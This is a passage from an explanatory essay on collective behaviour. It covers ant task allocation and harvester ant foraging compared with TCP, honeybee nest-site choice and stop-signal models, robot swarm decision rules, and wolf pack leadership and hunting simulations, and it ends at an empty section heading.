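In *Who needs 'lazy' workers?*, Charbonneau, Sasaki and Dornhaus (2017) studied 20 colonies of the small ant *Temnothorax rugatulus*, whose workers were idle about 61 per cent of the time. They marked each ant with a unique combination of colours, filmed the colonies and removed a fifth of the workers. In five colonies they removed the most active ants, which had spent 42 per cent of their time on tasks, compared with a colony average of 18 per cent. A week later the remaining ants were about as active as the whole colony had been, and some of the busy ones had previously been idle. In nine colonies the researchers removed the least active ants, and after two weeks no others had become idle in their place.

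The threshold model predicts both results, because the stimulus rises when a colony loses busy workers but not when it loses idle ones. Five colonies are too few to show that activity recovered completely, and Charbonneau and colleagues cite other studies in which colonies failed to replace lost workers. *Lazy workers are necessary for long-term sustainability in insect societies* (2016) reports a similar pattern without any removals: the least active tenth of the ants worked more when the most active tenth were resting.

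Workers can also take over a task for reasons the model leaves out. In the ant *Pheidole pubiventris*, small workers called minors normally look after the brood. Wilson (1985), in *Between-caste aversion as a basis for division of labor*, found that when he removed minors, the larger workers, called majors, became far more active and attended to the brood much more. Bonabeau, Deneubourg and Theraulaz (1998) showed that fixed thresholds can account for observations Wilson published in 1984. But when Wilson put the minors back in the 1985 experiment, the majors actively avoided them, though only near the brood. The majors apparently respond to the presence of minors as well as to the brood. If so, they might leave hungry larvae alone as long as enough minors were nearby.

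Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021) ran a more demanding test in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*. They built 120 colonies of 8 or 16 clonal raider ant workers, which are almost genetically identical within a line, and tracked how far each ant ranged from the nest. If two kinds of ant differ only in their thresholds, mixing them should make them behave less alike, because the more sensitive kind does the work before the other kind responds. Mixing ordinary workers with unusually large ones had this effect. Mixing young and old ants had no detectable effect, and mixing ants from two genetic lines made them behave more alike.

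Ulrich and colleagues had to let the ants in their model differ in how much their work lowers the stimulus, and the larvae in how much care they demand, to reproduce all three results. They did not measure these quantities directly, so the expanded model is a possible explanation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) still think varying thresholds are the likely reason some near-identical ants defend the colony more than others (*Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*).

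Honeybees fit the usual version of the model poorly. *Reappraising Social Insect Behavior through Aversive Responsiveness and Learning* reports that guard bees respond only to the strongest electric shocks and nectar collectors only to the strongest sugar solutions. The model would predict low thresholds in both groups. The paper suggests that what matters is how selective a bee is, which makes sense for nectar collectors because they should ignore weak nectar.

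### Harvester ants and the rate of return

Red harvester ants live in the deserts of the American Southwest and eat seeds. Foragers lose water in the dry air, and the colony gets water from the fats in the seeds they collect, so sending out too many ants on a poor day wastes water. The seeds are scattered, and the ants lay no trails to them. Each forager usually searches until it finds a seed and then goes straight home, so foragers return faster when food is plentiful. Waiting foragers just inside the nest touch the returning ones with their antennae, and they leave sooner when these contacts are more frequent.

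Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012), in *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information*, tested this in New Mexico, where Gordon, a biologist, has studied the same ant population since 1985. In 62 trials with 13 colonies, they blocked returning foragers from entering the nest for about three minutes. Fewer ants left the nest, and departures recovered some time after foragers began returning again.

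In the model by Prabhakar and colleagues, the departure rate rises by an amount c for each forager that returns with food and falls by an amount q for each one that leaves, down to a small minimum. The rate settles when c times the returns equals q times the departures. They set q at 0.05. If c is also 0.05, one ant leaves for each one that returns. If returns stop, the rate drops by 5 per cent per time step and halves in about 14 steps.

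The researchers fitted c separately to each trial. The error relative to the observed rate averaged 0.6 but reached 4.9 in the worst trial. Simulated departures followed the returns more closely than real ones did, perhaps because the model leaves out the weather and the shape of the nest.

In the larvae example, feeding makes further feeding less likely, but among harvester ants a successful foraging trip makes further trips more likely. This positive feedback ties departures to success rather than need, so a colony that is short of food will still send out few ants if few are coming back.

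### The comparison with internet traffic

A computer sending data over the internet also has to choose a rate without knowing how much the network can carry. Under the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), the receiving computer acknowledges the packets that arrive. The sender raises its rate by a small fixed amount while acknowledgements come in, and typically halves it when a packet goes missing. Prabhakar and colleagues described the ants' process as analogous to processes in computer networks, and titled a second paper that year *Anternet*. The internet's rule dates from 1988, before these papers, so engineers did not copy it from the ants.

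*A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems* (Suen and Navlakha, 2022) compares the ants with TCP. The ants treat slow returns as an early warning that seeds are scarce, and some versions of TCP treat them as an early warning that packets are queuing. Both also have a timeout. Harvester ants stop leaving when no forager has returned for 20 minutes, and start again only after a few scouts, called patrollers, have gone out and come back safely. A TCP sender that has waited about five times the expected delay drops back to its starting rate.

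Computers on the internet and harvester ant colonies follow different rules for changing speed. Suppose two computers share a line that can carry 12 packets a second, and one sends 10 while the other sends 2. The line is full, so both halve their rates, to 5 and 1. Each then raises its rate by one packet at a time until they reach 8 and 4 and the line is full again. The next round ends at 7 and 5, so the two are approaching equal shares. On Suen and Navlakha's analysis, harvester ant colonies multiply their rates both when slowing down and when speeding up. Two colonies with rates of 10 and 2 would drop to 5 and 1, then double back to 10 and 2. That suits colonies that compete for seeds, but on the internet it would keep slow users from catching up.

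The slowdown also has a different cause. Internet packets are delayed by congestion when there are too many of them. Pagliara, Gordon and Leonard (2018), in *Regulation of harvester ant foraging as a closed-loop excitable system*, report that harvester ants do not use up the food in their foraging area in a day, and that hot, dry conditions rather than a lack of food can stop them foraging. An extra forager therefore probably delays the others much less than an extra packet does. A TCP sender also detects lost packets, but ants may not detect failed foraging trips. Greene, Pinter-Wollman and Gordon (2013), in *Interactions with Combined Chemical Cues Inform Harvester Ant Foragers' Decisions*, cite an earlier experiment in which keeping foragers that returned without food out of the nest had no effect on foraging.

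The comparison supports the idea that a group can regulate a flow using only returning signals, without any member knowing the total capacity. It gives no reason to expect that the ants' rule would divide a network's capacity fairly or prevent congestion.

### Robots with thresholds

In *Ant-like task allocation and recruitment in cooperative robots*, Krieger, Billeter and Keller (2000) gave thresholds to real robots. Up to 12 of them, each 55 millimetres across, searched an area of nine square metres for tokens that stood for food and took them to a nest. According to Science News' *Calculating Swarms*, robots at the nest received the group's energy level by radio, and each went out when it fell below its threshold. In *The call of duty*, Krieger and Billeter explain that they gave the robots different thresholds because robots with the same threshold and information switch activity at the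 same time, which regulates the group badly.

Groups foraged more efficiently than single robots, but the benefit shrank once a group had more than about three robots, probably because they got in each other's way. The nest's energy stayed stable with three, six or nine robots but fell steadily with 12, although it never dropped below zero. The threshold rule may have made the crowding worse, since it sends out more robots when energy falls, whatever the cause. When food was clustered, groups did better if a robot that found some could recruit others.

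Later work made the rule more flexible. In *Self-Organised Task Allocation in a Group of Robots*, Labella, Dorigo and Deneubourg addressed the crowding problem with a method for adjusting how many robots forage. In 2016, Castello and colleagues used changing thresholds on simulated and real robots (cited in *Tunable Spatial Task Allocation with Application to Maritime Swarms*, 2026). *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes studies in which artificial evolution or learning produces the specialists. In one of them, swarms that had evolved successful specialisation did not go back to having every robot do every task.

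The main alternative is an auction, in which robots bid for tasks on a list. *A learner-free swarm approximates the explore-exploit equilibrium allocation* (2026) describes a swarm that uses no list, bids or prices. An agent joins in when a large enough share of its neighbours are active, without measuring whether the activity is beneficial.

### When the signal is wrong

A worker that follows the threshold rule compares a stimulus with a threshold and knows nothing else about the task, so a false stimulus can easily mislead it. Greene and colleagues showed this in harvester ants by dropping small mineral chips into the nest entrances of 23 colonies, about one every two seconds. When the chips smelled of both foragers and seeds, more ants went out to forage, although no extra food had arrived and each chip carried only about 3 per cent as much forager scent as a live ant. Blank chips and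 chips with only one of the two smells had no such effect.

Pest controllers can use a colony's normal work to poison it. Argentine ants carry their dead away from the nest, and *Alternative Methods of Ant (Hymenoptera: Formicidae) Control* (2021) describes how healthy ants may die from handling corpses contaminated with insecticide. The chemicals that mark a corpse are also present on live ants, but other compounds mask them until the ant dies. *Use of an Argentine Ant, Linepithema humile, Semiochemical to Deliver an Acute Toxicant* reports tests of an insecticide combined with extracts containing the corpse signal. An ant that removes a poisoned corpse is following its normal rule for handling the dead, which gives it no way to detect that the work now harms the colony.

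A false stimulus lasts especially long if work cannot lower it. Suppose the hunger signal in the earlier example sticks at 300. A and B will both feed the larvae almost every hour, however full the larvae are. The signal is also saturated, so doubling it to 600 raises B's chance of feeding only from 0.990 to 0.998, and the workers can hardly distinguish a large need from an enormous one. In the model by Pagliara and colleagues, saturation can even reverse the response. Fewer harvester ants leave the nest when too many return at once, which represents effects such as crowding in the narrow entrance.

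Groups of machines can have the same weakness if they choose work by reading a shared signal, such as an urgency score on each job in a queue. *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* notes that many threshold models assume that all workers receive the same cue. In an ant nest, each waiting forager has its own contacts, and someone who wants to mislead the colony must keep adding chips. One false entry in a shared queue, however, can reach every agent at once. If the agents are copies with the same threshold, they may also all start the same job together, as Krieger and Billeter's robots would have done.

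In *SwarmSys* (2025), a system of language-model agents, an agent becomes more likely to get similar work each time one of its contributions is validated. Practice similarly lowers an ant's threshold in the model by Theraulaz and colleagues. If the validation is faulty, an agent that does a kind of work badly could keep getting more of it.

An operator can detect some of these errors by watching whether work lowers the signal. If many agents work on a job and its urgency score stays high, either the job is too big for them or the score is wrong. Requiring two independent signals, as the harvester ants do, would make a false alarm harder to produce. Neither measure helps when the signal is accurate but the job is harmful. Unlike an ant, a language-model agent could in principle read a job's description and object to the job, but only if its instructions let it consider more than the score.

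## Honeybee house-hunting and robots that vote the same way

An ant colony can do several jobs at once and send foragers to more than one food source, but a honeybee swarm has a single queen, so all its bees must move into the same cavity. In late spring or early summer, the old queen and about half the workers leave the hive to a daughter queen and the other workers. The departing bees gather in a cluster nearby. Each carries a few drops of sugar solution, and they must choose a home before this food runs low.

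In American Scientist (2006), the biologists Thomas Seeley and Kirk Visscher and the engineer Kevin Passino describe swarms of up to 10,000 bees in which several hundred scouts look for a home. Fordham University reports that scouts made up 3 per cent of the swarm in Seeley's experiments.

### Searching and dancing

Scouts prefer a cavity of more than 20 litres with a small entrance, several metres above the ground and facing south. A scout that finds a suitable one returns to the swarm and performs the waggle dance on its surface. She runs forward while shaking her abdomen, circles back and repeats the run. The angle of the run gives the direction relative to the sun, and its duration gives the distance. Foragers in a hive use the same dance to report flowers. In the 1950s the German zoologist Martin Lindauer noticed that dancers on a swarm carried no nectar or pollen, and worked out that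 they were reporting nest sites.

A scout dances longer for a better site. After her first visit, she may perform 100 or more circuits for an excellent site but only a dozen or so for a mediocre one. She revisits the site several times, and each dance is about 15 circuits shorter than the last. As a result, a threefold difference in the first dance can become a sevenfold difference in the total. A scout that starts with 90 circuits performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in all, while one that starts with 30 performs 30 + 15 = 45.

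About 80 per cent of scouts that finish dancing for one site do not go on to dance for another. Support for a site therefore lasts mainly because its dancers recruit scouts that had no site to report, and these recruits dance for it only if they also find it good.

In one swarm filmed in July 1997, scouts advertised 11 sites over three days. No site dominated during the first half of the 16 hours of dancing. Then one gradually gained support, and in the last few hours all the dances were for it.

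### Five boxes on an island

Seeley and Buhrman (2001) tested how well swarms choose a home. They worked on Appledore, an island off the coast of Maine with almost no trees and so almost no natural homes for bees. Each swarm of about 7,500 bees could choose among five nest boxes, one holding 40 litres and the other four holding 15. In earlier trials, bees had preferred the large box but had accepted a small one when the researchers spoiled the large one. The large box stood in a different place each time, and the people who counted the bees did not know where it was.

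Four of the five swarms chose the large box. Swarms that picked at random would do this well about 0.7 per cent of the time. In two of the successful trials, scouts found a mediocre box about four hours before the good one, yet the swarm still switched. The swarms avoided the lock-in seen in Argentine ants, probably because dances for a mediocre site fade within a few visits.

The remaining swarm chose a mediocre box. Its scouts had visited the large one, but a swarm can choose only a site that scouts advertise by dancing, and for unknown reasons they hardly danced for it.

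Seeley and Buhrman also filmed dances for a large and a small box in two swarms. In one swarm, dances for the large box averaged 37.5 waggle runs and dances for the small box averaged 14.2. The scouts danced almost twice as long for the large box and made more runs per second. Halfway through, the researchers swapped the sizes of the two boxes, so neither the location nor an unusually lively group of scouts can explain the difference.

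The researchers judged the boxes by the bees' preferences. They had not yet measured whether colonies survive better in 40-litre cavities, though such a consistent preference seems likely to be useful.

### How the scouts know when to leave

Scouts may respond to a quorum, meaning a certain number of scouts at one site, rather than wait for the dancers to agree. The dances usually converge on one site before the swarm flies, but Lindauer saw two of his 19 swarms take off while dancers were still advertising two different sites.

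In *Choosing a home*, Seeley and Visscher (2003) compared the two explanations using four swarms. They attached each nest box to a dark hut with a window so they could count scouts inside the box as well as outside. They also listened for piping, a high-pitched vibration that scouts produce by pressing against other bees. Piping makes the bees warm their flight muscles to about 35 °C, so it marks the moment when scouts begin to act on a decision.

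In all four swarms, piping began once at least 10 to 15 scouts were at one box. Agreement among the dancers was neither necessary nor sufficient for piping to begin. In one swarm, it began when the dancers were almost evenly divided between the two boxes. In another, nearly all the dancing was for one box throughout, but piping started only when about 20 scouts were there, stopped when their number fell to about 10, and resumed when they came back.

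These counts showed only that piping and crowding go together. A later experiment, described in the *American Scientist* article, changed the crowding directly. The researchers put five identical boxes side by side, so that scouts visiting the spot spread out among them. The four swarms took 442 minutes on average to leave, compared with 196 minutes when they had a single box. The dances still pointed to one place, so a swarm waiting for its dancers to agree should not have been delayed.

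A quorum of 15 scouts at the box at one moment means that about 150 are visiting it in total, because scouts spend most of their time on the cluster. Researchers don't know how a scout senses the number. She may see the others, smell them or bump into them.

The bees usually take an hour or more to warm up, and dancing for the losing sites usually dies out in that time. The dancers therefore tend to agree after the decision, although the swarm still needs their agreement to fly in one direction.

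### Stop signals

Seeley and Buhrman noticed that when scouts gathered at one box, few gathered at the others. When they made the better box less suitable by widening its entrance, the number of bees at the mediocre box rose sharply. Competition for uncommitted scouts could explain this, but bees also have a more direct way of reducing support for a rival site.

A stop signal is a buzz about a fifth of a second long that a bee gives while butting her head against a dancer. Foragers use it in the hive, for example after something has attacked them at a food source. Seeley and five co-authors (2011) looked for it on swarms. They filmed 40 dancers at close range, and 23 of them received a total of 109 stop signals. One signal rarely has an immediate effect, but these dancers stopped about 36 seconds after the signals began. In 109 dances on three other swarms, the signals came mostly near the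 end, even in long dances, which suggests that they ended the dances.

The main experiment used two swarms, one at a time, each with a choice of two identical boxes. The researchers painted scouts at one box pink and scouts at the other yellow. They followed dancers with a microphone and noted which bee gave each signal. While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 signals from scouts that had visited the other box and only 24 from scouts that had visited the same box, a pattern biologists call cross-inhibition.

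After piping began, the pattern disappeared, with dancers receiving 185 signals from scouts of the other box and 210 from scouts of their own. Stopping all the dances at this stage probably helps bring the scouts back to the cluster before it leaves.

Two more swarms were given only one box. While they were deciding, 26 per cent of dancers received stop signals, compared with 66 per cent in the trials with two boxes. This fits the idea that most of the signals come from supporters of a rival site. The whole experiment involved only four swarms, but the difference between 213 and 24 is too large to be chance. It remains unclear how a scout recognises a dancer for the other site, though she may read the dance or notice an odour.

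### A model of two sites

A short equation describes how support for a site changes. Let x_A and x_B be the shares of scouts committed to sites A and B, and let u be the uncommitted share, so that the three add up to one. For site A,

dx_A/dt = g_A u − a_A x_A + r_A x_A u − s x_A x_B

The left side is the rate at which support for A changes. The right side has four terms.

- g_A u is discovery. Uncommitted scouts find A by themselves at rate g_A.
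- a_A x_A is abandonment. Supporters of A lose interest at rate a_A.
- r_A x_A u is recruitment by dancing. It needs both a dancer and an uncommitted scout, so it depends on the product of their shares. This is the positive feedback.
- s x_A x_B is the effect of stop signals. A supporter of B meets a supporter of A and makes her uncommitted again. The number s is the strength of the signal.

The equation for B is the same with A and B swapped. *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* (Pais, Hogan and colleagues, 2013) makes the rates depend on a site's value v. Scouts discover and recruit to better sites faster (g = r = v) and abandon them more slowly (a = 1/v). The strength of the stop signal does not depend on v.

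If the two sites are equally good and A is slightly ahead, subtracting B's equation from A's gives the rate at which A's lead changes. The discovery terms cancel because the sites are equal, and the stop-signal terms cancel because each site loses s x_A x_B. The lead therefore changes at a rate of (vu − 1/v) times its size, so it grows if u is greater than 1/v² and shrinks if u is smaller.

Stop signals break a tie between two sites by returning bees to the uncommitted pool, from which the site with more dancers then recruits more bees. The signals do not favour that site directly, because they take the same number of bees from each.

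At the tipping point u equals 1/v², and each site has half of the remaining scouts, or x = (v² − 1)/(2v²). Putting these values into the equation and setting the change to zero gives

s = 1/(vx²) = 4v³/(v² − 1)²

The swarm stays evenly divided if s is below this number and settles on one of the two sites at random if s is above it. The threshold is 1.69 for two sites of value 3 and 0.87 for two sites of value 5, so a swarm with s = 1.2 stays divided between the value-3 sites but settles on one of the value-5 sites.

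| Value of both sites | Threshold for s | Supporters of each site in an even split | Uncommitted share in an even split | Uncommitted share above which a lead grows | Result at s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.69 | 45% | 9% | 11% | The swarm keeps waiting |
| 5 | 0.87 | 48% | 5% | 4% | The swarm chooses one |

Waiting makes sense when both sites are poor, because the uncommitted scouts may still find a better one, but when both are good it would only waste food. In simulations by Pais and colleagues, a swarm stayed divided between two poor sites until a third, better site appeared, and then chose that one. If no better site appears, the swarm can break the tie by gradually increasing s.

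With v = 5 and s = 1.2, the equations settle with about 73 per cent of the group committed to one site, 23 per cent to the other and 4 per cent uncommitted. If a designer used these values and set the quorum at 80 per cent of the group, the swarm would clearly favour one site but never act. Either a lower quorum or a stronger stop signal would solve this.

### How far the model fits real bees

The numbers 3, 5 and 1.2 are in the model's own units, and nobody has measured s on a living swarm in these terms. Two of the model's assumptions are also doubtful for bees. One is that g equals r, which means more scouts join a site by finding it themselves than by following dances. Seeley and Visscher write that only a dozen or so of the several hundred scouts on a real swarm discover a suitable cavity. Discovery helps to maintain a tie because it keeps supplying both sites with new supporters. If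 discovery is rarer than the model assumes, weaker stop signals would be enough to break the tie.

The model also makes every scout that stops dancing a possible recruit again. Most real scouts that finish dancing do not dance again, and 17 of the 23 dancers that Seeley and his co-authors saw receiving stop signals just walked about on the cluster afterwards. Real stop signals may therefore free fewer bees for the leading site than the model predicts.

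Pais and colleagues cite the five-box experiment as evidence that swarms wait when the known sites are mediocre. They also mention a simpler explanation that fits the result equally well. Scouts recruit slowly to a mediocre site, which may give a good site time to overtake it without any deadlock. A better test would offer one swarm two equally poor boxes and another swarm two equally good ones, and check whether the first swarm waits longer than slow recruitment alone can explain.

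The effect of the stop signal may also vary with colony size. Bell, Hsiung and colleagues (2021), in *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size*, played artificial stop signals to foraging bees in hives and found that dances shortened more in large colonies than in small ones. The evidence is weak because the effect appeared when they set the cutoff between small and large colonies at 1,200 bees, but not at 1,000 or 1,500.

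### Speed, accuracy and failed moves

A swarm that decides quickly compares its sites less thoroughly. Passino and Seeley built a computer model of the process and varied the quorum. Low quorums gave fast but often poor decisions, because a few mistaken scouts could commit the whole swarm. High quorums gave better but slower decisions. The best balance between speed and quality was at 15 to 20 bees, close to the 10 to 20 at which real scouts begin to prepare for take-off.

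The rate at which scouts lose interest also matters. When dances in the model shortened faster than they do in nature, scouts stopped supporting sites too soon for any site to reach a quorum quickly. When dances shortened more slowly, two sites often reached a quorum at about the same time. The model worked best when dances shortened by 15 to 20 circuits per visit, and real scouts' dances shorten by about 15.

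More signalling also makes a choice faster but less accurate. In simulations for *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, strong recruitment and strong stop signals let the first few sites gain support before scouts had found or compared the rest. Larger swarms could distinguish between sites that were more alike, because random events among a few bees had less effect on the outcome.

Seeley and Visscher watched one swarm take off too early, while both boxes still had many scouts and strong dancing. They had freed the queen, usually kept in a cage, to see whether the move would succeed. The bees formed a cloud on both sides of a building. One part flew about 40 metres towards its box and stopped, while the other returned to the starting point. The swarm gathered again and left about an hour later, when most dancers favoured one site, and it reached that site.

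Lindauer recorded two similar cases, and in one of them the swarm lost its queen in the air, which meant the end of the colony. Scouts that sense a quorum at one site can't tell whether another site has reached one too. To check, they would have to sample dances all over the cluster, and a single scout that kept dancing for another site could then delay the move. Bees seem to accept a small risk of splitting to decide faster.

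A split is less serious for some other groups. Rock ant colonies often divide between similar nests and later reunite in the better one. Robots that can regroup this way could use a lower quorum than would be safe for bees.

Strong stop signals can keep a group from switching when the sites change in quality after it has chosen. In the model by Pais and colleagues, a committed group could stay with its option until the other had become much better. *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* (Bidari, Peleg and Kilpatrick, 2019) reports the same lock-in in a model of bees that visit two feeders whose quality switches back and forth. Supporters of the feeder that had been better silenced the few bees that had found the other one was now better.

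In their model, the foragers collected most when a bee at the better feeder converted others directly to it, without an uncommitted stage. But when Seeley and his co-authors modelled direct conversion between two equal nest sites, the swarm stayed deadlocked. A rule that suits a group that must keep adapting can therefore fail when a group must agree once, so engineers who borrow from bees have to decide which problem their robots face.

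### From a wanted result to a rule for each robot

Biologists who studied the ants' bridge had to infer the individual rule from the group result, but an engineer can choose any rule that produces the right result. *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* (Reina, Valentini and colleagues, 2015) turned the bee model into a method for designing such rules.

1. The designer states the group result, including how many agents must agree, how soon, and how small a difference in quality they must detect.
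2. The designer chooses discovery, abandonment, recruitment and stop-signal rates that produce this result in the equations for the whole group.
3. Multiplying each rate by the length of a time step gives the probability that a single agent acts in that step.
4. If agents can communicate only part of the time, the designer raises the probabilities for recruitment and stop signals to make up for it. Agents that are in contact a tenth of the time need probabilities ten times as high.

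In the first test, all the agents had to agree within 400 seconds and pick the better of two options whenever the qualities differed by at least 15 per cent. Reina and colleagues set abandonment to zero, since the group could never be unanimous if agents kept dropping out. They set the stop signal at 1, discovery at 0.6 times an option's quality and recruitment at 0.1 times its quality.

Suppose nearly all the agents support the worse option, B, and a few still support A. Under the equations, the majority for B is stable only if A's discovery rate is lower than the sum of B's discovery and recruitment rates. If A has quality 1 and B has 0.8, A's discovery rate is 0.6 and B's combined rate is 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56, so the majority for B tends to break up. If B has quality 0.9, its combined rate is 0.63 and the majority can last. The designer accepts the mistake of settling on B in that case because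 the options differ by less than 15 per cent. With a time step of 0.2 seconds, an uncommitted agent discovers A with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 in each step.

Reina and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each pair of qualities. When the two qualities differed enough, groups of every size except 10 chose the better option in at least 90 per cent of the runs that reached a decision. Groups of 10 did worse because a few chance events could change the result. A group ten times as large took only about 1.6 times as long.

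The second test used the rates from Pais and colleagues with a much stronger stop signal (s = 10) and a quorum of 80 per cent. Groups of 100 were already reliable with these settings.

The third test added movement. Five hundred simulated agents searched a flat area for two targets and could exchange messages only at a home base. One target had quality 0.7 and was 1.5 metres from home, and the other had quality 1 and was 2.5 metres away. As the equations predicted, the group favoured the better target although it was harder to find. When the targets were equally good, the group favoured the nearer one because agents discovered it sooner.

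The method works best when every agent is equally likely to meet any other. Reina and colleagues arranged this by making agents return home to communicate, much as scouts return to the cluster. Their moving agents were points that could pass through one another, so the tests leave out the crowding that made Krieger and Billeter's robots less efficient. The agents' rules also have no step for detecting a quorum. Scouts begin piping when they sense a quorum at the nest site, and a working group of robots would need some equivalent.

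### Robots outside the simulation

In 2016 Gabriele Valentini and colleagues tested a related voting method on 100 Kilobots, robots about three centimetres across that move on vibrating legs. Like honeybee scouts, the robots advertised better sites for longer.

Kilobots became known in 2014, when Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard had 1,024 of them arrange themselves into shapes such as a star. Each robot carried a description of the shape and worked out its position from its neighbours' messages. That same year, Justin Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Nagpal presented three climbing robots inspired by termites. The robots built walls and towers from blocks, and each decided where to put its next block based on the blocks it encountered, a form of stigmergy.

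Neither group had a central controller while it worked. But the researchers had given every robot the final shape in its instructions, so the robots were carrying out a plan. A bee swarm has to choose among sites that nobody knew beforehand.

Most large groups of robots in everyday use don't make decisions by voting. In July 2025, Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot and an AI model called DeepFleet that coordinates the robots' routes. In drone light shows, software typically calculates the flight paths before take-off. Both kinds of group have a central planner. Military drones aside, bee-like voting still seems to be used mostly in research in 2026. A warehouse owner already has a map and a reliable network, and so has little reason to let the robots work out an answer among themselves. The bees' method is more useful where communication is short-range and no one knows the options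 in advance, for instance in an underground search.

### Which conditions of the bees' vote the robots keep

The bees' vote works because scouts report what they found, check sites for themselves and all benefit from a good home. Reina and colleagues' agents report honestly because their program has them share their true commitment and their own signalling probabilities. An intruder, or a faulty robot that never changed its vote, would break the condition of honest reporting. The honesty of real scouts needs an evolutionary explanation because nobody programmed them.

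The robots also share one interest, since a single designer sets the goal for all of them. This would not hold for delivery robots from competing companies that had to choose a common charging station. Each company would gain by making its robots exaggerate the quality of the station nearest to them, so longer advertising would no longer indicate a better site.

A bee that follows a dance visits the site before she dances for it. In Reina and colleagues' simulations, an uncommitted agent that meets a supporter of an option may instead commit at once, with a probability that depends on the supporter's estimate of its quality. The moving agents occasionally re-estimate the quality of their option, but they can start recruiting others before they have seen it. One agent's overestimate can therefore spread further than one scout's mistake. Requiring agents to visit an option before recruiting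 for it would be closer to what bees do, but it would slow the group down.

Even if every robot inspects a site itself, their judgments may not be independent. Suppose a scout has a one-in-five chance of mistaking a poor site for a good one. If three scouts judge independently, all three will be wrong in only one case in 125, but three robots with the same flaw in their sensors or software may all be wrong in one case in five. Raising the quorum would then slow the group down without making its choice safer.

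## Wolf packs: who leads, how they hunt, and what was copied

Unlike ants and honeybees, wolves have leaders. *Alpha Status, Dominance, and Division of Labor in Wolf Packs* (Mech, 1999) describes the typical wild pack as a family in which the parents guide their offspring from the past one to three years. Most young wolves leave at one or two years old to find a mate and start their own pack, so usually only the breeding pair stays for long. Computer models suggest, however, that wolves can hunt together without any of them giving orders.

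### Where the alpha wolf came from

The older view of a wolf pack is that an "alpha" male and female hold down rivals who constantly compete for rank. This view came mostly from captive wolves. Keepers put together strangers from different places, and they formed a ranking from alpha down to omega. Mech thinks the labels probably suited captive groups, but he compares applying them to wild packs with studying human families in refugee camps.

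Mech spent 13 summers with a wild pack on Ellesmere Island in Arctic Canada, where the wolves got so used to him that he could watch them from a metre away. He never saw a contest for rank, though the wolves did defer to one another. Younger wolves crouched and licked their parents' mouths, and the breeding female did the same to the breeding male. In the summers of 1990 and 1991, Mech counted 35 times when the female submitted to the male and one when the male submitted to the female, as he approached her and her young pups in the den.

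These postures gave the male little control. He once tried for an hour to take a long bone from the female and failed. Mech argues that any parent dominates its young, so "alpha" adds no information. He would keep the word, if at all, for the few large packs in which several females breed.

### Who walks in front

The Ellesmere observations covered one pack in summer. *Leadership behavior in relation to dominance and reproductive status in gray wolves*, published by Peterson, Jacobs and colleagues in 2002, covers three packs watched in winter in Yellowstone National Park. The researchers noted which wolf was at the front of the line and counted a new "bout" whenever the leader or the activity changed. The dominant breeding pairs led 64 per cent of 591 bouts and 71 per cent of the 64 hours of travel. Breeding males and females led about equally often, with 199 bouts for the males and 181 for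 the females.

| Pack | Number of wolves | Bouts led by the dominant pair |
|---|---|---|
| Druid Peak | 7–8 | 206 of 290 (71%) |
| Leopold | 8–13 | 77 of 112 (69%) |
| Rose Creek | 14–23 | 97 of 189 (51%) |

The dominant pair led least in Rose Creek, the largest of the three packs, perhaps because it had more adults who could take a turn leading. With only three packs, the cause could also be something else particular to Rose Creek.

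A wolf further back in the line sometimes decides what the pack does. In 15 cases such a wolf broke ranks and led the pack in a new direction or into a new activity. Twelve of these wolves were breeders, and in all but one case a nonbreeder had been at the head of the line. Observers could identify which wolf started 104 activities, such as getting the pack up from a rest, and dominant breeders started 70 of them.

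A pack can survive losing its leader by replacing it. Someone illegally killed the Druid Peak pack's breeding male in early December 1997. By 8 December a male from Rose Creek had taken his place, and he went on to lead more than any other wolf in the study. One case is weak evidence of how often packs recover.

These parents lead mainly by moving first, and the others follow. Neither study describes a parent assigning tasks, which a central controller would do. Peterson and colleagues saw too few chases to analyse, so their percentages apply to travel and not to hunting.

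### Flocking without a leader

The models of wolf hunts belong to a line of work that began with simulated birds. In 1986 the programmer Craig Reynolds showed that his "boids" would flock realistically if each followed three rules, which the blog Isegoria summarises:

- Separation: steer away from flockmates that are too close.
- Alignment: turn towards the average heading of nearby flockmates.
- Cohesion: move towards their average position.

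Separation prevents collisions, alignment keeps the boids flying in the same direction, and cohesion stops the flock from drifting apart. None of the rules specifies a leader, a destination or the shape of the flock.

In *Wolf hunting strategy follows simple rules* (2011), Cristina Muro and colleagues simulated wolves that each followed two rules. A wolf moved towards the prey until it reached a safe distance, then moved away from other wolves that were also close to that distance from the prey. They reported that five such wolves tracked, pursued and encircled the prey much as wild wolves do. The simulated wolves sent no signals, had no ranks and needed to know only where the others were.

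Sometimes a simulated wolf moved back to keep its distance from the others and happened to end up in the path of the fleeing prey, which an observer could easily mistake for a planned ambush.

### How two rules make a ring

Escobedo, Dutykh and colleagues (2015), in *Group Size Effect on the Success of Wolves Hunting*, write the two rules as forces. Let R be a wolf's distance from the prey and d the safe distance. The prey's pull on the wolf is proportional to

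(1/R) × (1 − d²/R²)

With d = 1, the pull is 0.375 at a distance of 2 and zero at a distance of 1. At 0.8 it is −0.70, so the wolf backs away. Wolves also push one another apart, more strongly when they are close together. This push matters only when both wolves are near the avoidance distance, a second distance from the prey at which they start to want room to dodge.

A ring forms in four steps.

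1. Far from the prey, the wolves feel little except its pull, so they all run towards it.
2. As they get close, the pull weakens and they begin to push one another apart.
3. A wolf that is nearer to its left-hand neighbour than to its right-hand one gets a stronger push to the right. The prey's pull keeps it from leaving, so it slides around the prey until the two gaps are equal.
4. The prey moves away from every wolf. Once the wolves stand evenly around it, their effects on it cancel and it stays where it is.

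The ring is wider than the safe distance because the wolves also push one another outwards. With the model's usual settings, the pull and the pushes balance when

1 − d²/R² = (N − 1)k/8, where k = exp(−(R − a)²)

Here N is the number of wolves and a is the avoidance distance. For d = 1 and a = 1.5, a lone wolf stops at a distance of 1, while five wolves form a pentagon with a radius of 1.41. They do this without being told to, and the rules don't describe a pentagon.

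### When the ring breaks

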